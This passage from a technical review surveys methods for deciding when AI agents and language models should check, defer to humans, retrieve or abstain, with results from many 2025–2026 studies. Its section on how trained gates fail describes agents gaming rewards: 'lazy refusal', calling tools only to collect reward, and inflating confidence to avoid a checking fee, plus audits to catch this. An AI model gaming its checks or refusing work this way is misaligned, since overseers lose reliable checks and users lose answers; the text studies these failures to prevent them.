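With targets of 1%, SSV solved 43.1% of the puzzles with 2.87 checks per puzzle, compared with 44.2% and 5.32 checks when it checked every move. That is 46% fewer checks for a loss of 1.1 percentage points. Tightening the targets to 0.1% added checks without solving more puzzles, and loosening them to 30% did slightly worse than the random alternative. The checks in both tests used known solutions, which real users rarely have.

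A cheap verifier may also work well for some questions and badly for others. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends SSV to a pool of cheap verifiers. For each answer, the system picks one at random, favoring those that cost little and have agreed closely with the expensive check. Each verifier has its own pair of thresholds, because a score of 0.8 may mean different things from different verifiers. The system can measure a verifier's error only when it both picks that verifier and runs the expensive check, so it divides the measured error by the probability that both happen.

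They prove limits on false acceptances and false rejections across the pool, and they show that cost and accuracy approach those of the best single verifier. In tests on mathematics, logic and factual questions, the system cost less and was more accurate than SSV with either of two verifiers alone.

### A limit that holds at every moment

A hospital's contract may require the failure rate among released answers to stay at or below 5% at all times, so a guarantee for one chosen moment is not enough. Khosravi and Huo (2026) design a gate for such cases in *Conformal Selective Acting*. A specialist model keeps training on local data while in use, and an automatic verifier, such as a set of dosage rules, marks each answer as a pass or a fail.

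The method tests 15 possible thresholds by placing imaginary bets, starting with a stake of 1 for each. Whenever a threshold would let an answer through, the method bets that the failure rate is below the limit. The stake grows if the answer passes and shrinks if it fails. If the threshold is unsafe, its stake cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches a large number $K$ is at most $1/K$. A stake that reaches $K$ is therefore strong evidence that the threshold is safe. The gate uses the loosest threshold whose stake has reached $K$, and releases nothing if none has.

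With a limit of 5% and a bet of half the stake, a pass multiplies the stake by 1.025 and a failure multiplies it by 0.525. If $\delta$ is 0.05, the stake has to reach 600. That takes about 259 passes with no failures, and each failure adds about 26 more.

Khosravi and Huo prove that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the failure rate among released answers stays below the limit plus a small margin at every moment. The margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of released answers. The proof has three conditions:

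- The system sets the model and its scores before it sees each verdict.
- Looser thresholds never have lower failure rates.
- Safe thresholds stay safe until the next scheduled restart.

The last condition rules out the kind of change that causes the feedback problem. In the live training experiment on mathematics, the estimated safe threshold fell three times in eight rounds. A restart cancels every approval, and the gate then needs about 100 to 400 answers to approve a threshold again.

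The basic method also doesn't reduce the number of checks, because the verifier runs on every answer, including those the gate withholds. An operator who can get the verdict before release could just withhold the answers that fail. A variant keeps the guarantee by running the verifier on a random share of answers and using importance weighting, but checking 10% of answers can make approval take up to ten times as long.

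In 480 simulated runs on eight sets of questions, the method never exceeded its limit. The limits in the main comparison ranged from 5% to 25%, and the gate released between 29% and 72% of answers. The method also stayed within the limit in another 16 settings, where the researchers put the questions in deliberately difficult orders. It released no answers in nine of those settings, although Khosravi and Huo describe it as non-refusing in every setting. The limit covers all released answers together, so failures could still be much more common in one type of medical question than in another.

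### A limit on missing the right action

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, limit how often a robot overlooks a correct option. The robot's policy proposes ten movement sequences, and a learned model predicts the result of each. A vision-language model then describes the results and estimates how likely each is to be what the user wants, with "none of these" as an additional option. The robot keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold. If only one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the user a question, and if only "none of these" remains, it asks a person to take control.

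They set the threshold with *conformal prediction*, which uses past cases to decide how many options to keep. They collected 80 tasks, labeled the correct options at each step, and recorded the lowest probability the model gave to any correct option in each task. For a target of 85%, the threshold is the 69th highest of these probabilities, so the robot would have kept every correct option in at least 69 of the 80 tasks.

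If new tasks come from the same source as those 80, the chance that the robot keeps every correct option is at least 85%. The proof assumes that the tasks are independent and that the predicted results and their descriptions are accurate. The 85% is an average over tasks and over the calibration samples the designer might have drawn, and it does not apply to each kind of instruction separately. A robot that kept every option would also meet the target, but it would ask questions all the time.

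Yuan and colleagues tested a real robot arm that placed a cup in one of two bins. When instructions were ambiguous, an earlier method without calibration carried out a wrong movement in 8 of 20 trials, compared with 2 of 20 for the calibrated system. They then trained the policy on human corrections and recalibrated the threshold, because the policy now proposed different movements. Average success reached 85%, but the arm carried out a wrong movement in 2 of 20 trials with clear instructions and 4 of 20 with ambiguous ones. That difference could easily be chance, but it shows how an average can meet its target while one group falls short.

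The system also needed human intervention in fewer steps, about 6% compared with 16% for a gate based on disagreement in an ensemble of policies. Policies in the ensemble can disagree about movements that would all complete the task, whereas the calibrated system compares the results of those movements.

### New faults and shared data

*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens to an error limit when the agent meets a new kind of fault. The agents restart jobs, change access rights and delete files in 2,880 simulated cases built from 48 task types. The gate chooses among 37 checking plans based on information such as the age of the agent's data. The researchers used eight task types to adjust the gate's strictness, aiming for no more than 5% of all tasks to end in an unsafe action.

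With the gate, 1.9% of tasks across 16 new task types ended in an unsafe action, compared with 44.2% when the agent always acted. The agent completed 38.2% of tasks safely without help, and the gate passed 31.4% to a human. The researchers then set up the gate again, leaving out one kind of fault, and tested it on that fault. Unsafe actions rose to 26% when it was unclear whether an earlier action had gone through, and to 16% when only part of the data was up to date.

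The 5% target is an average over tasks, and Zheng and colleagues say it is approximate even for familiar faults, not a formal guarantee. Eight task types were too few for targets of 1% or 2%, so at those targets the gate passed nearly everything to a human. They also tested gates with a fixed budget, which have no error limit. At the same cost as a vote by two models, the gate reduced unsafe actions from 27.8% to 12.7%.

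A simple confidence gate ran no checks, so it did no better than always acting. A second verifier helped much less when it used the same outdated data as the first. Votes by two different models approved 62.9% of unsafe actions when the models shared a data source, and 22.9% when one used an independent source. Random checks of confident decisions can therefore miss a new problem if they rely on the same data as the agent.

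Data can also change after the check. In 36 tests with a real database, another program changed the data just before the agent acted, and every gate that relied only on verifier models let the same 12 unsafe actions through. A gate that tested every condition as part of the database update let none through. Changing the threshold would not have prevented these errors, because the information was correct at the time of the check.

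### Separate limits for different kinds of cases

A designer who can recognize the kind of case beforehand can run a separate copy of SSV for each kind. The theorem then applies to each copy, because it makes no assumptions about which answers arrive, but each copy has fewer answers to learn from. If 100,000 wrong answers are spread evenly over ten programming languages, the amount by which the error rate may exceed its target grows from 0.03 to 0.10 in each language. This amount would be larger for a rare language, and a new kind of fault has no copy of its own. The designer can reduce the amount by running more random checks, starting with the kinds of cases where an error would do the most damage.

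## Training the agent to decide when to check

Instead of setting a threshold, a designer can make the check one of the agent's actions, give it a price in the reward, and let the agent learn when to take it. The coding agent would then choose between merging patch A, B or C and running the test suite. A test run earns −5 and a wrong merge earns −100. The value of testing is

$$Q(s,\text{test}) = -5 + \mathbb{E}[V(s')],$$

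where $s'$ is the state after the agent has seen the result and $V(s')$ is the value of the best action there. For patch A, a perfect suite always leads to a right merge, so testing is worth −5, while merging untested is worth −10. An agent that has learned both values tests the patch. This agrees with the break-even rule, but the designer didn't have to calculate a threshold or measure how often tests help.

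The agent learns how often checks help by making them. If a stronger model is no better than the agent in an obscure programming language, calling it for that language won't raise the agent's reward, and the agent can learn to stop. Jitkrittum and colleagues needed a separate network to predict the stronger model's advantage. The agent can learn this only if the gate's inputs show which language the patch is in, and it has to make many calls first. The maze agents that Singi and colleagues trained this way each used about 70,000 expert calls.

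Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, penalize checks by multiplying the final reward by a factor below 1 for each check, rather than subtracting a penalty. If success earns 1 and the factor is 0.95, a check lowers the expected reward by 0.045 when the agent estimates a 90% chance of success, but by only 0.005 when it estimates 10%, so an agent that will probably fail loses little by checking. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) instead gives a language model a fixed reward for giving up, which it can do before any token it generates. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the model should give up when its chance of success falls below that reward (ignoring a term that keeps the model close to its original behavior).

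### Asking before it is too late

An agent that makes a series of decisions also has to choose whether to check now or later. Suppose the coding agent is about to convert a database table, with a 10% chance of getting it wrong. A check subtracts 5 from its reward and always leads to the right version. If the agent checks before the conversion, it loses 5. If it converts first and checks afterwards, it loses 5 plus a 10% chance of losing another 80 to restore the data, for an average of 13. If it never checks, it has a 10% chance of losing 100, for an average of 10. It should check now, but a gate that considers only the immediate reward would not trigger a check, because nothing breaks until later. If restoring the data carried no penalty, the agent could do better by waiting, since the output of its next command might show, without a check, whether the conversion had worked.

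Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, build a gate around this comparison, called Sequential Learning-to-Defer (SLTD). At each step, a treatment policy either acts or defers to a clinician for that step, at a cost $c$. Let $V_{\text{agent}}$ be the long-term value if the policy acts now, and $V_{\text{expert}}$ the value if the clinician does. Both assume that the gate may defer again later. The gate defers when

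$$\Pr\left(V_{\text{agent}} < V_{\text{expert}} - c\right) > \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a safety threshold. To estimate the probability, the method samples many models of how patients respond to treatment, all consistent with past records. It works backward from the last step in each model and counts the share of models in which deferring is better.

In an artificial test with eight states, one state earned −5 and the others earned 1. The policy made its mistakes two to four states before the bad one, where rewards were still normal, and SLTD learned to defer there. A version that considered only the immediate reward deferred in the bad state, after the harm had happened.

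The table also covers a diabetes simulator in which the patient's characteristics changed during the day. The "clinician" there was another trained policy.

| Gate | Artificial test: value | Steps deferred | Diabetes: value | Steps deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLTD | 8.0 | 51% | 36.9 | 40% |
| SLTD, immediate reward only | 5.6 | 100% | 36.8 | 41% |
| SLTD, assuming a patient never changes | 5.6 | 100% | 34.3 | 100% |
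| Permanent handover as an ordinary action | 3.0 | 51% | 13.3 | 0% |
| Policy alone | −1.8 | – | 13.2 | – |
| Expert alone | 5.5 | – | 34.2 | – |

Looking ahead made a large difference in the artificial test and almost none in the diabetes simulator, where the effects of a treatment appear quickly. SLTD also did better than the expert alone in both, because it kept the policy's decisions where they were better. The method in the fourth row is closest to treating a check as an action with a penalty, but it is a weak version because it hands over control permanently and learns without knowing what the expert would do.

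Joshi and colleagues also split the uncertainty at the first deferral in a sample episode into the part that came from the model of the patient and the part that came from chance. In both tests, only about 1% came from the model, so more data would hardly have reduced the uncertainty. Deferring was still worthwhile because the expert's actions led to better outcomes.

### A gate that learns when to plan

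Labiosa and Hanna train a gate to choose between a fast neural network policy and a planner in tasks where the agent must reach a goal as quickly as possible. The fast policy takes one step at a time. The planner searches ahead with an exact model of the environment, and the agent carries out the whole plan without reconsidering. The gate can select a short, medium or long plan, covering 15%, 30% or 50% of the maximum task length.

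Every step costs one unit of time, and planning costs an extra $\alpha$ per step of the plan. A plan of length $k$ therefore earns

$$-\alpha k - k.$$

With the usual $\alpha$ of 0.5, a ten-step plan gets a reward of −15. The plan is worth making if the fast policy would need more than 15 steps to get equally far.

The fast policy is an ensemble of four networks trained to copy the planner. In most environments, it trains on half of the 20 tasks, and the other half are unfamiliar to it. The gate receives a history of four observations, each containing the ensemble's uncertainty score (an entropy or a variance, depending on the type of action), the distance to the goal and the gate's own previous choice. Labiosa and Hanna train the gate with PPO.

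They tested it in five environments:

- **Box Push:** the agent pushes three boxes to their targets on a small grid, where one wrong push can make the task impossible.
- **DoorKey:** it finds a key, unlocks a door and walks to the goal.
- **Fetch:** it moves a robot arm with seven joints around obstacles.
- **Maze:** it finds its way through a grid of walls.
- **Navigation:** it moves freely around obstacles, in any direction.

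The table gives average returns over 30 training runs. Higher (less negative) is better.

| Environment | Trained gate | Best fixed strategy | Fast policy alone | Gate without uncertainty score | Choices given to the fast policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push | −24.3 | −44.7 (medium plans) | −133.0 | −73.9 | 44% |
| DoorKey | −25.1 | −27.2 (medium plans) | −135.2 | −27.9 | 24% |
| Fetch | −12.2 | −30.0 (long plans) | −132.4 | −16.1 | 77% |
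| Maze | −19.3 | −24.5 (long plans) | −56.2 | −25.0 | 51% |
| Navigation | −39.6 | −41.2 (short plans) | −140.8 | −41.2 | 20% |

The gate beat every fixed strategy, by a wide margin in Box Push and Fetch and a narrow one in DoorKey and Navigation. The last column gives percentages of choices, not steps. A plan covers many steps, so the planner controlled a larger share of each episode than these percentages.

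Without the uncertainty score, the average return fell from −24.1 to −36.8. Box Push accounted for nearly four-fifths of that drop. The losses elsewhere were small, but they were enough that the gate beat the best fixed strategy only in Fetch.

Removing the history lowered the average even more, to −43.5. Removing the previous choice lowered it to −27.0, and removing the distance to the goal, to −25.7. History may matter because four networks can all choose the same move even when it leads nowhere. In Navigation, the fast policy sometimes got stuck against an object, and the gate seemed to detect this and switch to planning. A threshold on the current uncertainty score could easily miss such a case. This evidence is indirect, however, because Labiosa and Hanna compare the gate with fixed strategies, not with a threshold on the same score.

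They also trained gates under different conditions. As the planning penalty $\alpha$ rose from 0.1 to 5, the gate planned less often, but the mix of short, medium and long plans stayed about the same. It had learned when to plan but not how to adjust plan length to the penalty. The gate did shorten its plans when actions sometimes went wrong at random. With a little of this noise, the share of long plans fell from roughly 20% to 5%, because errors build up when an agent follows a long plan without observing the results along the way.

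In a last experiment, the fast policy kept learning by training its networks on the planner's actions after each round. Because the gate called the planner in unfamiliar states, the training data came from those states. As the networks improved, their uncertainty fell and the gate called the planner less often, until the calls stopped in all three environments tested (Box Push, DoorKey and Maze). Returns rose over the same period, so stopping was justified.

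Labiosa and Hanna leave open whether the gate would detect a decline in the fast policy. By then the gate would no longer be running the planner, whose actions could have revealed the decline, so it would depend on the uncertainty score. The planner also has the advantage of an exact model, which most real agents lack. With a flawed model, planning could produce harmful flips, and the gate would also have to learn where the planner was unreliable.

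### Learning from labeled failures

A gate can also learn from examples of decisions that needed help. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) trains such a gate for a robot arm controlled by π0-FAST, a model that outputs each short movement as a series of tokens. The gate is a small network with about 300,000 parameters. It takes the entropy, negative log probability, and estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for every token in the series, and predicts whether the robot needs help at that step.

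The researchers tried two kinds of labels. For *strong labels*, a person marked each step where the movement did not contribute to the task. *Weak labels* record only whether the episode succeeded, so the network has to work out which steps were responsible. It gives each step a score $\ell_t$ and combines them into a score for the episode:

$$\tilde{\ell} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\sum_t e^{\lambda \ell_t}.$$

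With $\lambda = 6$, the result is close to the highest single score, so one very suspicious step is enough to predict failure. This fits the method's assumption that a failed episode contains at least one step where the robot should have asked. The method also assumes that a successful episode contains no such steps, which is less safe because a robot can make a bad move and recover.

The table compares both versions with a conformal threshold on entropy. The first three columns use familiar tasks and the step-by-step labels. The last two come from an analysis of timing.

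| Gate | Accuracy | Needed requests made | Requests that were needed | First request in failed episodes | Requests per successful episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong labels | 89% | 78% | 80% | Step 5.6 | 0.71 |
| Weak labels | 76% | 19% | 85% | Step 7.9 | 0.12 |
| Entropy threshold | 50% | 76% | 32% | Step 6.9 | 0.46 |

The gate trained on weak labels detected failing episodes, but usually too late. The strongly trained gate requested help about two steps earlier, but caused more interruptions in episodes that would have succeeded anyway. The entropy threshold caught almost as many of the steps that needed help, but two-thirds of its requests were unnecessary. Its designers set it to miss at most 20% of needed requests, not to maximize accuracy, so the accuracy column is a slightly unfair comparison.

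The network in *INSIGHT* learns to predict failure, but its training doesn't cover the resources help requires or whether help would work. A designer still has to set a threshold on its output. Reinforcement learning accounts for both the resources and the benefit, but the agent has to try the check many times to learn them. A supervised gate can be trained without calling for help, using only recordings that someone has labeled.

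### Rewarding a language model for useful calls

*LocalAgent* combines labels with reinforcement learning to train a model, based on Qwen3-VL-4B, that decides whether two photographs show the same physical object. The model can answer directly, or mark a suspicious region in each image and send both to a verifier that compares their texture and geometry.

The labels come from running the untrained model on each training question with and without the verifier's results. A question is labeled "no tool" if the model answers it correctly without those results, and "use tool" if it answers correctly only with them. The researchers relabel some questions in both groups as "uncertain" so that the model does not treat the labels as strict rules.

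Training then combines three rewards, for a correct answer ($R_{\text{acc}}$), for tool use that fits the label ($R_{\text{tool}}$), and for correct formatting ($R_{\text{fmt}}$):

$$r = \begin{cases} \alpha R_{\text{acc}} + \beta R_{\text{tool}} + \gamma R_{\text{fmt}} & \text{if right},\\ \alpha R_{\text{acc}} + \max\left(\min(\beta R_{\text{tool}} + \gamma R_{\text{fmt}},\, \delta),\, -\epsilon\right) & \text{if wrong}.\end{cases}$$

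Here $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. The small constants $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ limit what the model can gain or lose from tool use and formatting when its answer is wrong. For example, suppose a wrong answer scores 0 for accuracy, 0.3 for a suitable tool call and 0.2 for good formatting. A plain sum would give the model a reward of 0.5. With $\delta = 0.1$, it gets only 0.1.

The trained model called the verifier on 12.1% of questions and averaged 80.7% accuracy, compared with 75.8% for a model trained on the same data without tools. Without the labels, it called the verifier on 30.7% of questions and accuracy fell to 79.4%. The average time per question was 337 milliseconds, compared with 258 for answering directly and 610 for calling the verifier every time. But on one of the six question sets, the trained model's accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 82.9% for the untrained model.

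The gate is only moderately selective. It called the verifier on 11.3% of the two-image questions that a baseline model got wrong and 6.8% of those the baseline got right. On multiple-choice questions, the figures were 22.5% and 13.7%. Most of the baseline's errors therefore did not trigger a call, and some of the gain in accuracy may come from the training itself.

Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025), in *Pay-Per-Search Models are Abstention Models*, reward a language model for correct answers and penalize it for each search. The model learns to search mainly when it cannot answer correctly without searching. Training requires no labels marking which questions the model can answer. A designer can then remove the search tool and treat an attempted search as "I don't know".

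A fixed penalty per search has a drawback, because some questions need several searches and others need none. *SAAS* (2026) penalizes every search on questions the model can answer alone. On questions that need searching, it penalizes only searches beyond the fewest that led to a correct answer in the model's own attempts. If it is unclear whether a question needs searching, it does not penalize searches. It applies the penalty only when the final answer is fully correct, so that the model does not give up searching before it has learned to search well.

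### A habit that ignores prices

Reinforcement learning doesn't always teach an agent to check selectively. In one experiment, Ding and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a data file without telling it the separator, the quotation mark or the number of header lines to skip. The model could test each of these separately, or write code based on a guess and see whether it worked. Each test multiplied the final reward by $d_u$, and each attempt to run code multiplied it by $d_c$. File names gave hints, and the best guess about each feature was right about 67% of the time.

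Whether to guess first depends on the prices. Suppose $d_u$ is 0.8. All three guesses are right about 30% of the time. Compare testing all three features before running the code with guessing first and testing only if the guess fails:

| Factor for each code run | Test first | Guess first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 (cheap) | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 0.41 (expensive) | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning never ran code before its first test, whatever the penalties for testing and running code. Neither did the untrained model. Training raised the average reward from 0.229 to 0.259, mostly by reducing the number of tests, but did not teach the model when to skip them. This may be because the training method, GRPO, can only reinforce behavior that the model tries, so a model that always tests first may never learn that running code without a test sometimes earns more reward.

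Ding and colleagues then trained a small separate network to predict the format from the file name, and gave the network's probabilities to the model. Even before reinforcement learning, this made the model guess first more often when the penalty for running code was small. After training, its average reward was 0.268, 3.5% higher than with ordinary training. The gain is small, but the training data for both models already contained this information, and the ordinary model had not learned it.

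In a simpler test, Qwen3-8B made better decisions when it knew the probabilities. One of three boxes holds a prize, and the model can commit to a box or look inside one first, but each look multiplies the prize by a factor $\gamma$. The researchers' rule is to look first unless the most likely box has a probability above $\gamma$. The model followed this rule in 23% of puzzles when it did not know the probabilities and in 94% when it did, but in only 20% when it knew them and could not reason before acting. The rule is not always optimal. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and $\gamma = 0.6$, committing immediately earns 0.50 on average and looking first earns at most 0.48. But knowing the probabilities also raised the model's average reward from 0.476 to 0.625, and the reward does not depend on the rule.

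### Following a requested level of confidence

Training normally fixes how a gate weighs errors against checks, so a designer who needs to penalize errors more heavily has to retrain it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called RLEC to train one language model to follow a confidence target $p$ that the user writes in the prompt. The model either answers or abstains, and abstaining could also trigger a check.

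A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-p/(1-p)$. If the model's chance of being right is $q$, the expected reward for answering is

$$q - \frac{p}{1-p}(1-q) = \frac{q-p}{1-p}.$$

This is positive exactly when $q > p$, so the best policy answers when its chance of being right exceeds the target. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a target of 0.5 and 9 at a target of 0.9.

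An earlier attempt with the same reward had failed because the model abstained equally often whatever the target. He et al. traced this to GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts abstain and six are wrong. The abstentions then score 1.73 and the wrong answers −0.58, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9. The two targets differ only in that penalty, and the division removes the difference. Some of it remains only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

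RLEC leaves out the division. In the same example, the wrong answers score −0.25 when the penalty for an error is 1 and −2.25 when it is 9. Questions with very high targets can then dominate training, so RLEC multiplies all rewards by $(1-p)^b$, which does not change when the model should answer, and raises $b$ from 0 to 1 during training. The abstention rate fluctuated sharply when $b$ was fixed at 0, and the model again failed to distinguish the targets when $b$ was fixed at 1.

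In a model with 4 billion parameters, abstentions rose from about 19% to 49% as the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, averaged over eight benchmarks, but this was still short of the 90% required at the highest target. The model did worst on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of questions about obscure facts. Even a larger model with 30 billion parameters could answer only 8% of these correctly, and it still answered so many that it scored −0.13, where refusing every question would score 0.

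A *calibration reward* gives the designer a confidence figure instead of a decision. In RLCR, a method by Damani and colleagues, the model states a confidence $c$ with each answer and receives

$$y - (c-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score for one answer, so the average reward is highest when $c = q$. A model that is right half the time earns 0.25 on average if it states 0.5, and nothing if it states 1. It therefore loses reward by exaggerating.

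He and colleagues compared the two methods by letting the RLCR model answer only when its stated confidence reached the target. RLEC violated the targets less than RLCR with both models, though only slightly less with the larger one. Its overall score was higher with the larger model and lower with the smaller one. When the two methods answered the same share of questions, their error rates were similar. RLCR stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1, so a designer could not set a threshold between 0.8 and 0.9, while RLEC responded to changes of 0.01 in the target. However, a designer can combine RLCR's stated confidence with other information before deciding.

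### How trained gates fail

Researchers have seen agents fail by **always checking**. The model in the file experiment always tested first, and two variants of SLTD deferred at every step in the artificial test. Joshi and colleagues report the best setting for each variant as ranked by a value that excludes the penalty for deferring, which makes constant deferral look better than it is. The clearest sign of this failure is that the agent checks equally often when the penalty for checking changes. A designer can test for this by training or prompting the agent with several penalties, including one so high that checking cannot be worthwhile.

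Some agents have also ended up **never checking**. In the diabetes simulator, the agent that could hand over permanently never did, and it achieved almost exactly the same value as the policy alone. Search agents may fail in a related way by refusing to answer, which takes much less work than running several searches. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this "lazy refusal". It bases the reward for refusing on how often the model could already answer the question, and lowers the reward further when a batch of training attempts shows that the policy is collapsing.

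Constant abstention can be a correct result of training, though. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a model trained without a penalty for errors answered one logic puzzle wrongly in 48.4% of attempts and never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it was wrong in 7.8% of attempts and abstained in 70.3%. With a penalty of 5, it always abstained. Under that penalty, the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 83%, and without a penalty it had been right about 52% of the time. Unless it could tell which answers were likely to be right, abstaining every time was the best policy. A designer should therefore compare the abstention rate with the break-even probability before concluding that training has failed.

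**Collecting reward for tool use**, where the model calls tools just to earn the reward, is so far only an expected failure. *LocalAgent* caps the tool reward to prevent this, but does not report a training run in which it happened. Removing all positive tool and format rewards from wrong answers lowered accuracy slightly, from 80.7% to 80.2%, so a small reward for a sensible call seems to help. Signs of the failure would be a rising number of calls with no gain in accuracy, and calls whose results the model ignores.

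**Becoming confident to avoid the fee** is another expected failure. Suppose an agent with two actions must check, and incurs a fee, whenever its policy entropy exceeds 0.5. With probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, its entropy is 0.56, so the fee applies. If training moves the probabilities to 0.85 and 0.15, the entropy falls to 0.42 and the agent avoids the fee, although it still prefers the same action and has no new information about it. Losses from wrong actions discourage this, but only weakly if errors are rare or their consequences arrive late. None of these studies reports such a case, but Ma and colleagues found that ordinary training made a language model more overconfident even without a fee for checking.

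The risk is greatest when the fee trains the same network that produces the confidence signal. Labiosa and Hanna avoid this by training their fast policy only to copy the planner and letting only the gate learn from the fee. Ding and colleagues also train their small file-format predictor separately. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the policy together with a threshold that adapts to the policy's changing scores. On two sets of multi-step reasoning questions, this cut costs by up to 30% compared with other cost-aware methods, without making the answers less reliable.

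To detect false confidence, a designer needs to audit a random sample of the decisions the gate lets through unchecked. If the agent checks less often because it has improved, the error rate among these decisions should stay the same or fall. If it has only learned to avoid the penalty for checking, that error rate will rise while its confidence stays high.

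## Testing whether selective checking earns its cost

A gate can pass an audit of its unchecked decisions and still save nothing. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. An error costs 100, a check costs 5, and the check is perfect, so it repairs every error it examines and spoils nothing. These are the possible results:

| Rule | Checks | Errors caught | Spent on checks | Lost to errors | Total cost |
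|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Always check | 1,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Random 20% | 200 | 20 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 9,000 |
| Gate A | 200 | 60 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Random 40% | 400 | 40 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Gate B | 400 | 90 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Gate A catches three times as many errors as random checks would, so its signal works, but its total of 5,000 is the same as for checking everything. Gate B saves 2,000 compared with checking everything.

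If a gate checks a share $r$ of the decisions and catches a share $k$ of the errors, the total cost is $5{,}000r + 10{,}000(1-k)$. This is lower than the cost of random checks at the same rate when $k > r$, but lower than the cost of checking every decision only when $k > (1+r)/2$. A gate that checks 20% of decisions therefore has to catch more than 60% of the errors to cost less than checking them all.

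The result also depends on how much each check costs. If a check costs 20, always checking costs 20,000 and never checking costs 10,000. Gate A then costs 8,000 and gate B costs 9,000, so both gates are better than always or never checking, and A is the better gate.

### The rules a gate has to beat

A designer should compare a gate with at least five alternatives:

- never checking
- always checking
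- random checks at the same rate
- a fixed schedule with the same budget, such as every fifth decision or the first 200
- no checks, with the money spent on a better first attempt

Comparing the gate with random checks tests whether the signal helps at all. Comparing it with the schedule is a stricter test if errors cluster in time. Suppose the agent is new to a repository and makes 60 of its 100 errors in the first 200 decisions. Checking those 200 costs 5,000 in total, the same as gate A, and requires no confidence signal. Labiosa and Hanna's planning gate beat every fixed strategy they tried, but a strategy that never varies is easier to beat than a well-timed schedule.

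The last alternative is to have the agent think longer on every decision, without a gate. Suppose this adds a cost of 1 per decision and reduces errors from 100 to 20. The total cost is then 1,000 + 2,000 = 3,000, the same as with gate B.

A designer who has already run the check on every case in a test set doesn't need to run the random rule, because its average result lies on a straight line between the results of never checking and always checking. When one check affects the agent's later decisions, this shortcut is valid only for a rule that picks whole episodes at random, so the designer has to run any rule that picks single steps at random.

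The number of errors in the test limits its precision. If a gate catches 60 errors out of 100, its true catch rate could easily be between 50% and 70%, which puts the total cost of gate A between about 4,000 and 6,000. A test set with thousands of decisions but only 20 errors would give an even less precise estimate.

### Comparing gates on the same recordings

Two gates may get different results only because the agent produced different answers in each test. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (Chhikara, 2026) avoids this by recording the agent once and replaying the recording to each gate. The agent is a language model that answers questions requiring facts from several passages, and it checks an answer by retrieving more passages, up to three times. Chhikara recorded the model's answer and stated confidence before any retrieval and after each one. A gate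 steps through the recording until its rule for answering is met. Every gate is tested on the same answers and passages, so any difference in results comes from the gate.

The basic gate answers when the model's stated confidence is at least 0.7 and otherwise retrieves. If confidence is still too low after three retrievals, it withholds the answer. Chhikara compares this gate with fixed numbers of retrievals. The results for those fixed numbers also show how a random rule would perform with the same average number of retrievals as the gate. For example, to average 0.44 retrievals per question, the random rule retrieves once for 44% of questions and not at all for the rest.

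| Model | Questions | Retrievals per question | Right answers, gate | Right answers, random rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | HotpotQA | 0.44 | 70.7% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | HotpotQA | 0.42 | 60.9% | 55.3% |
| Mistral Small 4 | HotpotQA | 0.07 | 42.1% | 41.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | MuSiQue | 1.16 | 45.6% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | MuSiQue | 1.10 | 41.7% | 36.5% |
| Mistral Small 4 | MuSiQue | 0.26 | 15.9% | 16.8% |

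Stated confidence was clearly useful in three of the six cases. Mistral was so overconfident that its gate hardly ever retrieved. Accuracy with all six gates was far lower than with a rule that always retrieves three times, which reached 83% to 89% on HotpotQA and 55% to 62% on MuSiQue. For GPT-OSS on HotpotQA, always retrieving is the better choice if a right answer is worth more than about 14 retrievals.

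Chhikara then calibrated the confidence figures and kept the threshold at 0.7. Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose in all six cases, by 16 to 41 percentage points, but this measure alone is very misleading because it excludes unanswered questions. On MuSiQue, Mistral's accuracy rose from 15.9% to 45.5%, but it answered only 7.3% of the questions, so the share of all questions it got right fell to 3.3%. It also retrieved about eleven times as often as before.

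The change may still be worthwhile if wrong answers do enough harm. For every 1,000 MuSiQue questions, calibration prevented 387 wrong answers from GPT-OSS but also lost 167 right ones, and it required 1,430 extra retrievals. Ignoring the extra retrievals, the calibrated gate is better if a wrong answer does more than 0.43 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Accuracy alone isn't enough to decide this, because the choice depends on what happens to the questions the model leaves unanswered.

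The calibration also stopped helping partway through a task. Chhikara fitted it to answers given before any retrieval, where it reduced the expected calibration error from 26–44 points to about 2. After the third retrieval, the calibrated confidence figures were less accurate than the uncalibrated ones for all three models. A gate that can act at several points in a task may need a separate fit for each point.

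Replay is also limited because the passages come in a fixed order, whereas in live use a decision to retrieve would affect the model's next query. The passages also include those that the dataset marks as relevant, so retrieval works better than it normally would. Averaged over the three models, one more retrieval corrected an answer 17.7% of the time and made a correct one wrong 3.6% of the time.

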